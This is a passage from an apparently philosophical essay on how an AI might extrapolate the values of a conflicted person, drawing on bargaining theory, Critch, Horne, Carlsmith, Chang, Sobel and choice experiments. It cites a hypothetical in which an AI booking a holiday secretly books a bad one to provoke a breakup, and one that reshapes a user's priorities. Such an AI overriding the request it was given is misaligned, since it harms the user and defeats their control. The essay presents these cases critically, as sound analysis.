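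An AI could copy the influence each part of Ana already has over her, but that influence may have odd origins. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, suggests that even "dumb" subagents (the goal-directed parts of a larger agent) may keep significant influence that they locked in early, while others become highly intelligent. It gives childhood goals as an example. If Ana's family taught her at six that good daughters stay close to home, copying each part's current influence would preserve that lesson as well as her love for her family.

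Some parts may deserve no weight at all. Suppose Huck Finn's conscience and his sympathy for Jim bargain with equal weights over whether to turn Jim in or protect him. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options, and each side's worst outcome as the fallback, Nash's method gives each side's preferred option a probability equal to that side's weight. Jim would therefore have a 50% chance of being returned to slavery. To prevent this, the designer has to correct Huck's beliefs first or exclude his conscience from the bargaining. Fred's hatred of Steve raises the same problem. Bargaining was supposed to spare the AI from judging between parts, but the AI has to make some of those judgments before the bargaining can start.

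The designer also has to decide how many choices the parts should bargain over at once. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is split equally between two moral theories. One strongly prefers that she give the money to reducing extinction risk and slightly prefers that she kill the one. The other strongly prefers that she not kill and slightly prefers that she give the money to homeless people.

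If Jenny makes the choices separately, Nash's method has her toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she makes them together, each theory loses only on the choice to which it assigns lower stakes. She lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories.

So the AI should bargain over as much of Ana's life at once as it can. She might take the post on condition that she spends every summer with her parents, a trade the AI would miss if it treated her job and her holidays separately. But nobody can list all the choices of a lifetime in advance. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty, and they rely on common sense about which decisions to bring before the parliament.

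Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude in their draft that Nash's method is worse than at least one version of adding, partly because its answers depend on how one divides up the decisions. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which method is better.

### Rewarding the better forecaster

So far, Care and Work have disagreed only about what matters, but they might also disagree about the facts. Ana may expect her father to get worse when she thinks about her parents, and expect him to be fine when she thinks about the post.

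Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a machine whose two owners want different things and expect different things to happen. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Each owner judges the policies by their own beliefs.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, they get 20 each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. They both prefer this bet, but a robot that always gives their interests the same fixed weights can't carry it out.

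Critch proves that under every Pareto-optimal policy, the machine evaluates each owner's interests using that owner's own beliefs, and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner had assigned to what the machine then observed. Over time, the owner who predicts better gains influence over what the machine does.

In Ana's case, her AI gets two monthly reports that her father is stable. Work had given each report a probability of 0.8, and Care had given it 0.4. They started with equal weights, so Work now has 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and Care has 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. Care's share has dropped from a half to a fifth. If the scores haven't changed, the weighted sum is 8 for going, 6.8 for splitting and 2 for staying. After a single report, Care's share would have been a third, and going and splitting would have tied.

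Good news about her father is a sensible reason for Ana to worry less about leaving, but the AI could account for it just by correcting Care's beliefs. Critch's rule also reduces Care's say over everything else, including whether Ana comes home for Christmas, because Care was too pessimistic about her father's illness.

The forum writers Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, call the theorem a partial solution but "somewhat cruel". A part could lose its values because it understood the world less accurately. They add that if parts must divide limited computing power between working out their values and modelling the world, parts with simple values have an advantage. Counting publications is easier than judging whether your mother feels loved, so Work might have more capacity left for forecasting.

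In Critch's defence, the theorem describes a deal that both owners would welcome beforehand, since each expects to win the bet. He also assumes that they have heard each other's views and still disagree. If they share the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the theorem reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. CEV's *knew more* clause would give both parts the AI's beliefs, so a designer can avoid the cruelty by correcting beliefs before the bargaining starts. Critch also doesn't offer Pareto optimality as a complete standard of fairness, and a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob completely is Pareto optimal too.

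He adds that if an individual works roughly like a mixture of outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, a shift towards one set of values might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question. After two good reports, Ana might feel she had discovered that research matters more than family, when she had learned only that her father was stable. An AI that saw her values change during extrapolation would need to check what had caused the change.

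### How Ana actually decides

Kulveit and Hadshar also offer a simple model of a divided person, in which parts with different goals share a picture of the world and an aggregation process turns what they want into action. "What Ana wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the individual parts want, or what a better process would produce from the same parts. Bargaining schemes usually keep the parts and replace the aggregation process.

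Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar give an example of how this can go badly wrong. You ask an AI to find a nice place for a holiday with your partner. The AI simulates years of your inner dialogue and concludes that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone. It also concludes that you could get over this fear by staying at Pete's for a while, and that part of you would prefer somebody less selfish. It infers that you want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

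The AI may have understood every part of you correctly, but you still asked for a holiday. You decided that in your own way, with your fears, your loyalties and whatever else goes into staying with someone. The AI replaced your way of deciding with a better negotiation that you never agreed to.

Serving only what the process produces can also be dangerous. In another of their examples, you ask an AI to help you be more productive at work, and it makes you stop caring about your friends, family, sports and art. It has done what you asked at the expense of the parts of you that lost out when you made the request. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that making the parts more capable and improving how they bargain would solve the problem, partly because nobody knows whether the parts would grow in proportion. *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit's follow-up, argues that AI alignment still lacks good mathematics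 for agents made of smaller agents.

Suppose Ana has promised her father that she'll stay through the winter, and she doesn't break promises. The AI could record the promise as extra points for Care, but then enough points for Work would outweigh it, whereas for Ana a promise limits which reasons she will weigh at all. A designer could add a rule to the procedure that no bargain may break a promise. This is a good fix, but it requires the AI to know how Ana makes decisions as well as what each part of her wants.

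In his 2025 work on coalitional agency, Ngo treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate. Because a coalition can't foresee every decision it will face, he thinks its members should bargain over methods of deciding rather than over particular outcomes. He looks for methods that each member does best by following honestly, such as dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose.

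For Ana, this might mean Work controls her working week and Care controls her weekends and holidays. Or Work could draw up two schedules and Care could pick one. The arrangement could include her rule about promises from the start. Ngo also sketches a more elaborate design, with a betting market for predictions, an auction for plans and a vote on values, though he describes the work as vague and tentative.

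One commenter doubted that coalitions add anything. Two agents that merge will want a deal that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and the commenter argued that such a deal always produces an agent with a single utility function, perhaps one chosen by a coin toss. Ngo answered a similar objection by saying that this works for ideal bargainers but fails once they can mislead each other or break their word.

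The scores for Care and Work could be exaggerated even if an AI read them directly from a model of Ana's mind, because people mislead themselves. Ana may have got into the habit of imagining the worst about her father because it always ended the argument about leaving. An AI that took her fears at face value would give Care more than its share.

### Whether a compromise keeps the conflict

Splitting her time settles Ana's decision but leaves most of her conflict in place. On the train she may wish she were still at the laboratory, and by Sunday evening she may not want to leave her mother. But she keeps acting on both values, so neither is likely to fade from disuse, as both might if the AI took over everything her two sides agreed on. Someone who thinks Ana is right to care about both would consider this close to the best available outcome.

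The coin toss settles the decision just as fairly but does much less for the conflict, because afterwards Ana acts on one value and mostly just remembers the other. When splitting was worth only 4 to each side, the coin toss had the higher product, 25 to 16, but that product is calculated before the toss and ignores what happens to the losing side over the next ten years. If the aim includes preserving both values, the AI has a reason to prefer the sure compromise, even though its expected score is lower for both sides. The AI could represent this by lowering the scores for staying and going, but the reason comes from a view about what is good for Ana, not from Care or Work.

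A compromise can also fail both sides. A settled scientist might think that serious research can't be done in a half-time post, and a settled daughter might feel that a Saturday visit doesn't help a parent who needs her on Tuesday. Both should then give splitting a low score, and a careful AI would notice. Some choices allow no compromise. If a woman is torn over whether to have a child, the most a bargaining procedure can offer her is a gamble or a delay.

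## Letting the present person decide

A gamble is a strange way to decide whether to have a child. The woman could decide for herself instead, with an AI that answers her questions and then does as she says. People usually make such decisions themselves, and doing so requires no weights, delegates or fallbacks. But people often choose badly, as Fred did when he asked for the wrong box, and extrapolation was meant to correct that. So anyone who wants the present person to decide has to explain why her idealized self shouldn't decide for her. One explanation is that she has many idealized selves, and only she can choose between them.

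### Greenie's ideal selves

*Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) opens with a morning when Horne could write, read a novel, go for a run or call his parents, and his reasons don't favour any one of these. That hardly matters for a morning, but he thinks the same is true of choices between whole lives. It would be careless to choose a life by tossing a coin, though that is a sensible way to choose a box of cereal.

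Some philosophers expect subjectivists to avoid this problem. Subjectivists hold that a person's reasons depend on what the person wants, or would want after idealization, and it seems desires could all be ranked by strength. Horne argues that idealization makes the problem worse. It removes some options, such as drinking a glass of petrol you mistook for gin, but adds others, because you may have reason to do things you've never considered. You might love kiwi fruit if you tried it, or find that Morris dancing, an English folk dance, filled a gap in your life you hadn't noticed.

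Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology or an eco-terrorist. Even a fully informed and consistent Greenie could find it absorbing to blow up coal-fired power stations and enjoy the company of other eco-terrorists. Philosophers who believe in objective moral reasons can rule this life out because of what it does to other people, but it remains an option if all of Greenie's reasons come from her own desires.

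Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could contemplate all these lives and find them equally attractive, but then she would have no advice to give. Or perhaps nobody could hold them all in mind and still compare them. In that case extrapolation would have multiple endpoints, with several ideal Greenies, some of whom loathe each other. The eco-terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfort, and the conservationist would be horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence.

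Horne also sees no reason why an ideal self must keep every value the person started with. Greenie the investor might ruin her health but gain so much else that the trade is rational by her own standards. If ideal selves can make such trades, a person has many more possible ideal selves. He mentions a Greenie who also wants to care for her elderly parents, which puts her close to Ana's position.

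Horne stipulates that Greenie would flourish as an eco-terrorist, so the example shows what subjectivism permits but doesn't show what real people are like. The ideal selves of an actual environmentalist might all be fairly similar.

### Elegance and closeness

Horne objects to choosing the ideal Greenie whose values form the most elegant system. If elegance is a standard from outside Greenie, Horne argues, subjectivists have no right to use it. If it is part of what "ideal" means, all the ideal Greenies already meet it, so it can't help us choose between them. A very demanding standard might leave only one Greenie, but someone would have to show this, and Horne sees no reason to expect it.

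Closeness to the present person is a more appealing tie-breaker. The AI would choose the ideal Greenie who keeps most of what the actual Greenie values, much as Armstrong's method stays near a person's starting preferences. Horne objects that closeness has no obvious measure. The AI could count the values that survive, or consider how strongly or for how long Greenie has held them, but there might still be ties. The closest self also might not have the richest set of values, because an ideal self who begins with only a few may acquire many more by working out what would justify them.

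He also thinks it is a mistake to treat some ideal selves as more Greenie than others. Each is Greenie with her errors corrected, and if she started with many errors, the corrected version should look very different.

Horne's argument works against the claim that the closest self is the real Greenie. But Armstrong favors staying close because a long series of revisions can go badly wrong while every step looks like an improvement, and Horne's argument doesn't remove that danger. The danger gives an AI reason to be careful with distant Greenies, but it doesn't follow that the nearest one should decide.

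### From voters to a trustee

Horne also considers a vote among the ideal selves. Suppose seven ideal Greenies vote on three careers. Three rank investing first and biology second, two rank biology first and conservation second, and two rank conservation first and biology second. Investing wins a simple vote, even though the other four rank it last. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. Biology then wins with 9 points, and the other careers get 6 each.

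Horne is fairly confident that some voting method could overcome the technical problems. The result might well be moderate, because the more extreme Greenies would tend to cancel each other out. He mainly objects that a vote would cut the actual Greenie off from her own reasons. She could never do the calculation herself, and if she heard the result, it might not move her, since the winning side may have voted for reasons that contradict one another.

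An AI could do the calculation for Ana, so that part of the objection matters less here, but the part about motivation still applies. If she learned that her ideal selves favoured the research post by 60 to 40, she could reasonably wonder why that should determine her choice.

Horne's own solution is that a person should do what their chosen ideal self would want them to do, where the chosen self is the one they would pick to be if they knew about all the candidates. Horne compares this self to a trustee, who judges what would be good for the person they act for, rather than a delegate, who carries out instructions. Greenie's chosen self can therefore overrule her present wishes. Horne thinks people already reason a little like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a high-powered job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

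Horne argues that Greenie can make the final choice, even though her ignorance and inconsistency were the reason for idealizing, because idealization has made all the candidates well informed and consistent. He adds that choosing gives her some ownership of her life even if she dislikes every candidate.

But she is free to choose the eco-terrorist. Horne imagines her thinking, "Wow, I never knew I had it in me." He uses the example to argue that people wouldn't always choose the self most like them, but it also shows that his solution does nothing to protect bystanders. If Fred chose while he was furious with Steve, he might pick an ideal Fred who hates Steve with perfect consistency. To protect Steve, a designer would have to add a rule that doesn't come from Fred's choice.

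Horne also considers people who change their minds. Suppose Ana chooses the ideal scientist on Monday and starts acting like the ideal daughter on Tuesday. By then, her ideal selves are idealizations of a woman who has committed to science and perhaps signed a lease abroad. If one of them would still go home after considering this, Ana makes no mistake by following that self. If none would, she is following a self that is no longer among her options.

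Horne acknowledges that the solution depends on the choice having a definite result. If Ana looked at the ideal daughter and the ideal scientist and couldn't choose, her conflict would remain unresolved. The choice is also hypothetical, because nobody can survey all their possible ideal selves. An AI using Horne's solution would have to predict what Ana would choose, so she might never actually decide anything.

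### Advisers, not authorities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that predictions of this kind should have authority over anyone. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. He can't explain why, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, galaxy Joe is at a very long distance from the present Carlsmith.

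Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he might also become an egoist if he read a certain novel, and that change wouldn't show whether the novel had enlightened or brainwashed him. He can't check either change against an independent truth about value, because he is exploring a view on which no such truth exists.

Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves can be useful advisers, but that a person still has to decide which of them to trust. A friend of his was upset by the idea that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that "your counterfactual self does not bind you," and that the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that produced it.

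Carlsmith also thinks that people who only ever try to match their idealized selves would get stuck. Suppose Ana's rule is to do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, the rule can't guide her, because what she would do is exactly what she hasn't decided yet. At some point she has to choose without a model to copy, and he regards such choices as part of creating oneself.

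A commenter on the essay argues that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to reflection, because they might give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. Ana is sure that both her parents and her research matter, and is unsure only how to choose between them. So she might welcome reflection about the choice but refuse any that could make her stop caring about either.

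### Commitments that create reasons

Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how a choice can be more than arbitrary when there is no standard to meet. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, offers one in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), arguing that we find some of our reasons and create others by an act of will. One rational person may have most reason to work on Wall Street, while another has most reason to teach or to go scuba diving. She doubts that passive facts about their psychology can explain this difference, which seems to express who they are.

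In her later paper *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) applies this to love. When you promise to do something, an existing rule about keeping promises gives you a reason to do it. But when you commit yourself to a partner, Chang argues, the commitment itself is the source of the special reasons you then have.

Commitment can help settle a choice when the options are on a par, Chang's term for options that can be compared, although neither is better and they aren't equally good. If staying and going are on a par, Ana can commit herself to her research and so gain a reason to go that she didn't have before. She would be helping to set the exchange rate *k* rather than discovering it, and she wouldn't have to disown Care.

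If Chang is right, an AI has a strong reason to wait for Ana. Suppose it predicts with near certainty that she will commit herself to her research next month. Until she does, she doesn't have the reason that her commitment will create. If the AI accepted the post for her today, it would be acting too early, even if its prediction was accurate. Horne's solution gives the AI less reason to wait, because it requires only a hypothetical choice.

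It is hard to see how willing something could create a reason for it, and Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. She argues that existing norms, values and human interests can't adequately explain them. A sceptic might say that Ana simply picks an option and then feels better about it. Ana might also abandon her commitment after a bad first winter abroad, and it isn't obvious what would make that a mistake.

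Chang's view has some support in ordinary life. People who have committed to a partner don't usually reconsider whenever they meet someone equally suitable, and we don't think this makes them irrational. But this doesn't help Ana while she is unable to commit, and she may want to reflect more before she does.

### Torn about how to reflect

Ana could reflect alone in the mountains, where she usually feels ambitious, or talk it over with her mother's friends, who would make her feel needed. Work would prefer the mountains, and Care would prefer the conversations. The AI might work out which method an idealized Ana would choose, but it would already need a method of idealizing her to do so. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to "vote on it using the best procedure".

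Asking whether the person would endorse the method afterwards doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well describe the experience as seeing the light. More checking doesn't clearly help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies approving every step, but then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Wherever he stops, a longer process might have found a mistake.

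Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar similarly argue that simple attempts to make AI systems take meta-preferences into account only move the conflict up a level. They suspect that people have many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, possibly infinitely many. One stable version of Ana might want less ambition and another less guilt, and neither would have an internal reason to change.

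Charlie Steiner accepts this in a comment on their post. He thinks any process that claims to find a single stable outcome must be putting "its thumb on the scales" somewhere. He thinks many of the outcomes are good and none is the only right one, so people just need a reasoning process that is trustworthy by their own standards. Kulveit replied that he was less worried about the number of outcomes than about people setting up a process they don't understand. He expects reasonable results from humans deliberating for thousands of years, but he wouldn't trust a series of increasingly powerful language models to deliberate about how to train the next one. Steiner thought this was fair.

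Steiner's view works well for Ana if reflection could leave her settled in either life and she would now regard both as good. It helps her less if she stays torn, since she still has to choose. It also relies on her standards for good reasoning, which may conflict too. But even if Care and Work disagree about the mountains, they might both reject reflection that involves hypnosis, lies or sleep deprivation. Carlsmith points out that people who can't agree on a voting procedure may all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. Ana could therefore rule out many ways of reflecting without finding the best one.

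### Small steps

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, apparently the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, offers another response to the regress. The commenter had already written about a similar process, probably in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), which proposes a precisely specified goal for an AI.

The idea is to improve the person's situation in small steps, with each improved version of the person approving the next. We don't need to know the ideal way to reflect if we can find a slightly better position from which to think about it. For humanity, an early step might be to remove the risk of extinction or some destructive conflicts. Another commenter says that someone struggling with a philosophical problem while cold, tired and stressed should deal with those things first. Ana could start by getting some sleep. Once rested, she might ask for an accurate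 account of her father's health, and then decide whether to ask for more time.

The first commenter doesn't expect this to settle everything. After a few steps fix the most obvious and urgent problems, people still face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what to value. Even the early steps involve value judgments. A person isn't a single coherent entity, so different ways of idealizing them could lead to different balances between their desires. The commenter thinks this is easier to see in groups, where the first steps can fundamentally change the balance of power, but also important for people with inner conflicts.

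This could happen to Ana. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Care and Work each start with a weight of 0.5, and each step happens to reduce Care's weight by 5% of its current value. Each new Ana approves the next step because the change is small. After eight steps, Care's weight is just under a third, and the option with the highest total has changed from splitting her time to moving abroad, though no version of Ana agreed to give up splitting her time.

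The AI could guard against this by regularly asking the original Ana, or an accurate model of her, whether she accepts the total change so far. She would catch some bad changes, but she would also block some good ones, because Yudkowsky's medium-distance volitions are those that a person wouldn't accept without a long education. The AI would also be relying on the present Ana as its fixed standard.

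### Who is the present person?

The present Ana may not be a neutral judge between Care and Work, because the weight she gives each of them changes from day to day. If Care's weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then on about 36% of days she would choose to stay, on 33% to go, and on 30% to split her time. If the AI asked her only once, it would mostly learn how she weighted Care and Work that day.

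Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar compare serving only the output of a person's inner process to relying on a vote, which represents voters' preferences imperfectly. The Rat Man, for example, might have sincerely told an AI that he felt only love for his father.

Letting the present person decide also leaves open whether the AI should follow what the person says he has decided or what he does. An AI that followed Huck's stated decision would return Jim to slavery, while one that followed his actions would help Jim escape. Huck's actions are better than his stated decision, but the reverse is true of a drinker who sincerely resolves to stop and then pours himself a glass.

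A more radical objection, also from the comments on Carlsmith's essay, is that nobody can choose their advisers independently of their own history. Ana's decision would depend on which advisers she imagines and how she consults them. Her upbringing and circumstances have already influenced which advisers she thinks of and which she trusts.

Ana may not need to be neutral to have the right to decide, though. We let people choose their own careers because they have to live the life they choose, not because we think they are impartial between their desires. Working out what to choose may also matter to them in itself. A commenter on the post by Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar argues that thinking and arguing about our values is one of the things we value. On this view, an AI should leave such decisions to people wherever possible, even if it could decide better than they would.

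An AI that defers to Ana can still be careful about when it asks her. If she says she wants to split her time when asked after Sunday lunch with her mother, and says so again on Thursday in the laboratory, the AI has good reason to treat this as her decision rather than a passing mood. If her answers keep changing, it can tell her so, which she may find useful. But the institute still has its deadline, and if the AI acts on her last answer, the outcome will depend on the day she gave it.

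## Whether inner conflicts outlast information and reflection

An AI that gets a different answer from Ana every few days could help her learn more and think longer before it acts on the latest one, or it could predict what she would say after doing so. If good reflection always ended conflicts like hers, it would hardly matter whether a designer wanted to resolve, preserve or bargain over them, because none would be left when the AI had to act.

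### What more facts can do

Carlsmith doubts that facts alone could settle such a conflict. He examines a view, associated with David Hume, that we can learn from facts about the world how to reach our ends, but not which ends to have. On this view, if Ana can't work out from her present, imperfect knowledge how to weigh her parents against her research, she couldn't do so with perfect knowledge either. She would know everything about both lives and still have to decide how much to care about each.

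Carlsmith suspects that idealization looks more powerful than it is because people think of the easy cases. In one of his examples, Alfred takes Doggo to the park to make him happy, and the only fact he needs to learn is that Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing. A machine built to make paperclips is also an easy case if its goal is written in one place in its program, because its designers can give it more knowledge without changing the goal. But Carlsmith thinks people's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought, so anyone who gives them more knowledge also has to decide how to untangle these.

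Thinking harder leads to a similar problem. When a principle clashes with an intuition, Ana has to decide how much the principle's simplicity should count. Scientists have some reason to favour simple theories, since these often turn out to be true, and Carlsmith considers using the same standards for values. But scientists can check their standards against the truth, and on the view he is examining, there is no way to do this for values, so it's unclear why the same standards should apply.

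David Enoch raises the related question of why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to improve those desires. He argues that we charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time did depend on it, whatever the watch showed would be right. Sobel answers that desires are about options, and that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, where the taster cleans their palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each.

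This answer explains how information can end a conflict even if Carlsmith is right about the logic. Suppose Ana spends a month at the institute and finds that the job is mostly applying for grants. Her wish for the job might fade, because it isn't what she thought. But if the work is as good as she hoped and her mother is as lonely as she feared, Ana now has two well-informed desires and still no way to weigh them against each other. Information can also add options, as Horne pointed out, so she might discover a third life that she wants as well.

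Carlsmith's argument shows that information doesn't have to end a conflict between final values, but it doesn't show how often people have such conflicts or how often learning more would change what they want.

### Can one person appreciate every life?

In Carlsmith's argument, Ana can know everything about both lives. Two philosophers have argued that nobody could know this in the way full information accounts require. Sobel (1994) called the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati argued against it a year later in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*.

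Kurt Norlin explains in his review of Rosati's paper that these accounts require a person to imagine her possible lives as well as understand them intellectually. Rosati argues that no one can do this for all her possible lives from a single perspective, because what a person can appreciate depends on what she is like. After twenty years of looking after people, Ana might understand her father's silences in a way that a busy scientist never would, but be unmoved by a laboratory result that would have thrilled her after twenty years of research. If each perspective excludes the other, she can't fully appreciate both lives at once.

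Rosati also denies that a fully informed self has authority over the actual person. She thinks the account identifies people with their current motivations, so it can't properly address what kind of person to be, since someone's ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations, so the account can include them. This seems right, but it doesn't help much if the ideals also conflict, as they might if Ana admires both the devoted daughter and the dedicated scientist.

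The first of Sobel's four objections is that idealized selves from different times may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and Williamson meant their parliament to answer this objection. Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that his original proposal already involved looking at a spread of possibilities. He thought there was no such thing as too many voices, though the available hardware could model only so many. This is a reasonable answer about computation, but the parliament would still have to settle the disagreement.

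Sobel objects that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave them unable to experience another without bias. If Ana tried the research life first, she might find life at home dull by comparison. To avoid this bias, Sobel imagines someone who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But he argues that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed so much. He also worries that the process would drive the person insane. A designer could stipulate that Ana stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane through the process might be too unlike Ana to speak for her.

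Yudkowsky avoids the amnesia by having the AI work out a person's values and apply them to an abstract model of the lives she might lead, so she doesn't have to live them all or forget any. He also questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wants it to judge the experience by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later.

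He admits that this moves much of Sobel's difficulty into the problem of working out a person's values. He also has no good idea how a model could value conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

The heroin example is a good reason not to give every possible future self a full vote. But Yudkowsky's reply relies on a person's current values, and Ana's current values conflict with each other. If the AI judges both lives by those values, it avoids the bias of living one before the other, but it still has to decide between Care and Work.

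*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* takes nearly the opposite approach. It argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. So if Ana became a scientist who pitied the daughter she might have been, her pity wouldn't make the daughter's life worse. The AI could ask how each version of Ana feels about the life she leads. If both are happy, though, the AI again lacks an exchange rate, this time between their happiness, and can't say which life is better.

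Sobel's last objection is that an idealized self might be so used to perfection that it would think the ordinary person better off dead. Yudkowsky replies that this judgment treats the ordinary life as a loss compared with the idealized self's own. He would convert it into a judgment of outcomes, as with Ana's reluctance to move, and give the idealized self an accurate model of the ordinary person's reactions, so that it could see how much that person would enjoy even modest improvements. This is his most convincing reply, but it helps little with Ana's conflict, which doesn't come from comparing her life with a perfect one.

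Sobel may be asking for too much precision. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and an account of what is good for someone can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a definition of baldness can leave it unclear whether some people are bald. An AI can still rule out a miserable life without having lived it. But if the account doesn't rank Ana's two lives, anyone who defends it this way concedes that her conflict can outlast information and reflection.

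These arguments also imply different outcomes. If Rosati is right, extrapolation may have multiple endpoints, with several well-informed Anas who each appreciate something the others miss. Carlsmith's argument allows for a torn endpoint, where one Ana appreciates everything and still can't choose.

### The case for convergence

Many conflicts may still disappear long before a person reaches such limits. Ana's beliefs about her father may be wrong, and she may not know about all the jobs she could take. Suppose the AI finds a job within driving distance of her parents that scores 9 for Care and 9 for Work. Both parts prefer it to splitting her time. Care would still rather she stayed at home, which scores 10, and Work would rather she went abroad.

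But the new post makes this disagreement much less important. Splitting her time was the best original option only if *k*, the exchange rate between Care and Work, was between 0.5 and 1.75. The new post has the highest total whenever *k* is between 1/9 and 9. Ana could be very unsure how much her parents matter compared with her research and still know which job to take.

This is probably the best reason to expect good reflection to make the five positions agree in practice. An AI that is good at finding options could often make a conflict harmless without changing what the person values. It would help less with the woman deciding whether to have a child, because no option is close to both having a child and not having one.

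Carlsmith suggests that a person's idealized selves might agree on a lot, even if not on everything. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. He hopes that many ways of reflecting might lead to roughly the same values. In a comment under his essay, however, he guesses that where individuals end up depends a fair amount on where they start.

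Some reasons to expect different people to converge apply less to the parts of one person. People can pool their evidence, hear unfamiliar arguments and notice one another's biases. Care and Work already share one memory and one education, so they have less to teach each other, and they may have the same blind spots. Ana might learn more about what she owes her parents from a friend who moved abroad than from years of arguing with herself.

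People's values might also converge because there is a truth about what is valuable, which careful thinkers would eventually find. But agreement between people wouldn't guarantee that each person was free of inner conflict. The truth might be that parents and research both matter enormously and that neither matters more. Everyone could then agree about value, and Ana would be as torn as before.

Ana might also stop feeling torn because she got used to the life she chose. That could be good for her, but it would be weak evidence that she chose correctly, since she might have got used to the other life just as easily.

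### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Nobody can observe a fully informed Ana, but researchers can show people that their choices conflict with a principle and see what they do. Most of these experiments use lotteries, because decision theorists have precise principles, or axioms, for choosing between them.

In 1968, K. R. MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate such principles, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky similarly gave people arguments for and against their choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few of Slovic and Tversky's subjects revised their choices. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Slovic and Tversky had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices.

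Nielsen and Rehbeck used real money and asked people about the principles first. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six principles illustrated with coloured circles. For each one, they could have a later choice made according to the principle or make that choice themselves. About 85% chose to have the principle applied. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each principle, which only about 10% selected.

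The subjects then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. People who had endorsed a principle violated it about as often as people who hadn't (30% versus 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance). Finally, the subjects saw each violation of a principle they had endorsed next to that principle. They could change their choices, drop the principle, do both, or change nothing.

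Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people. Of the six principles, it tested only independence, along with its reverse. The table shows what people did when they saw that they had violated a rule they endorsed. In most rows, a few percent responded in some other way.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
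| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you rejected changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
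| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances of the higher prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck think the 47% were correcting what they saw as mistakes. The 37% who kept both seem more like Ana, since they still endorsed a principle and a choice that violated it. But some of them may just have been tired. People left 31% of violations alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where choosing for oneself cost $1 and people had more violations to review, the share left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

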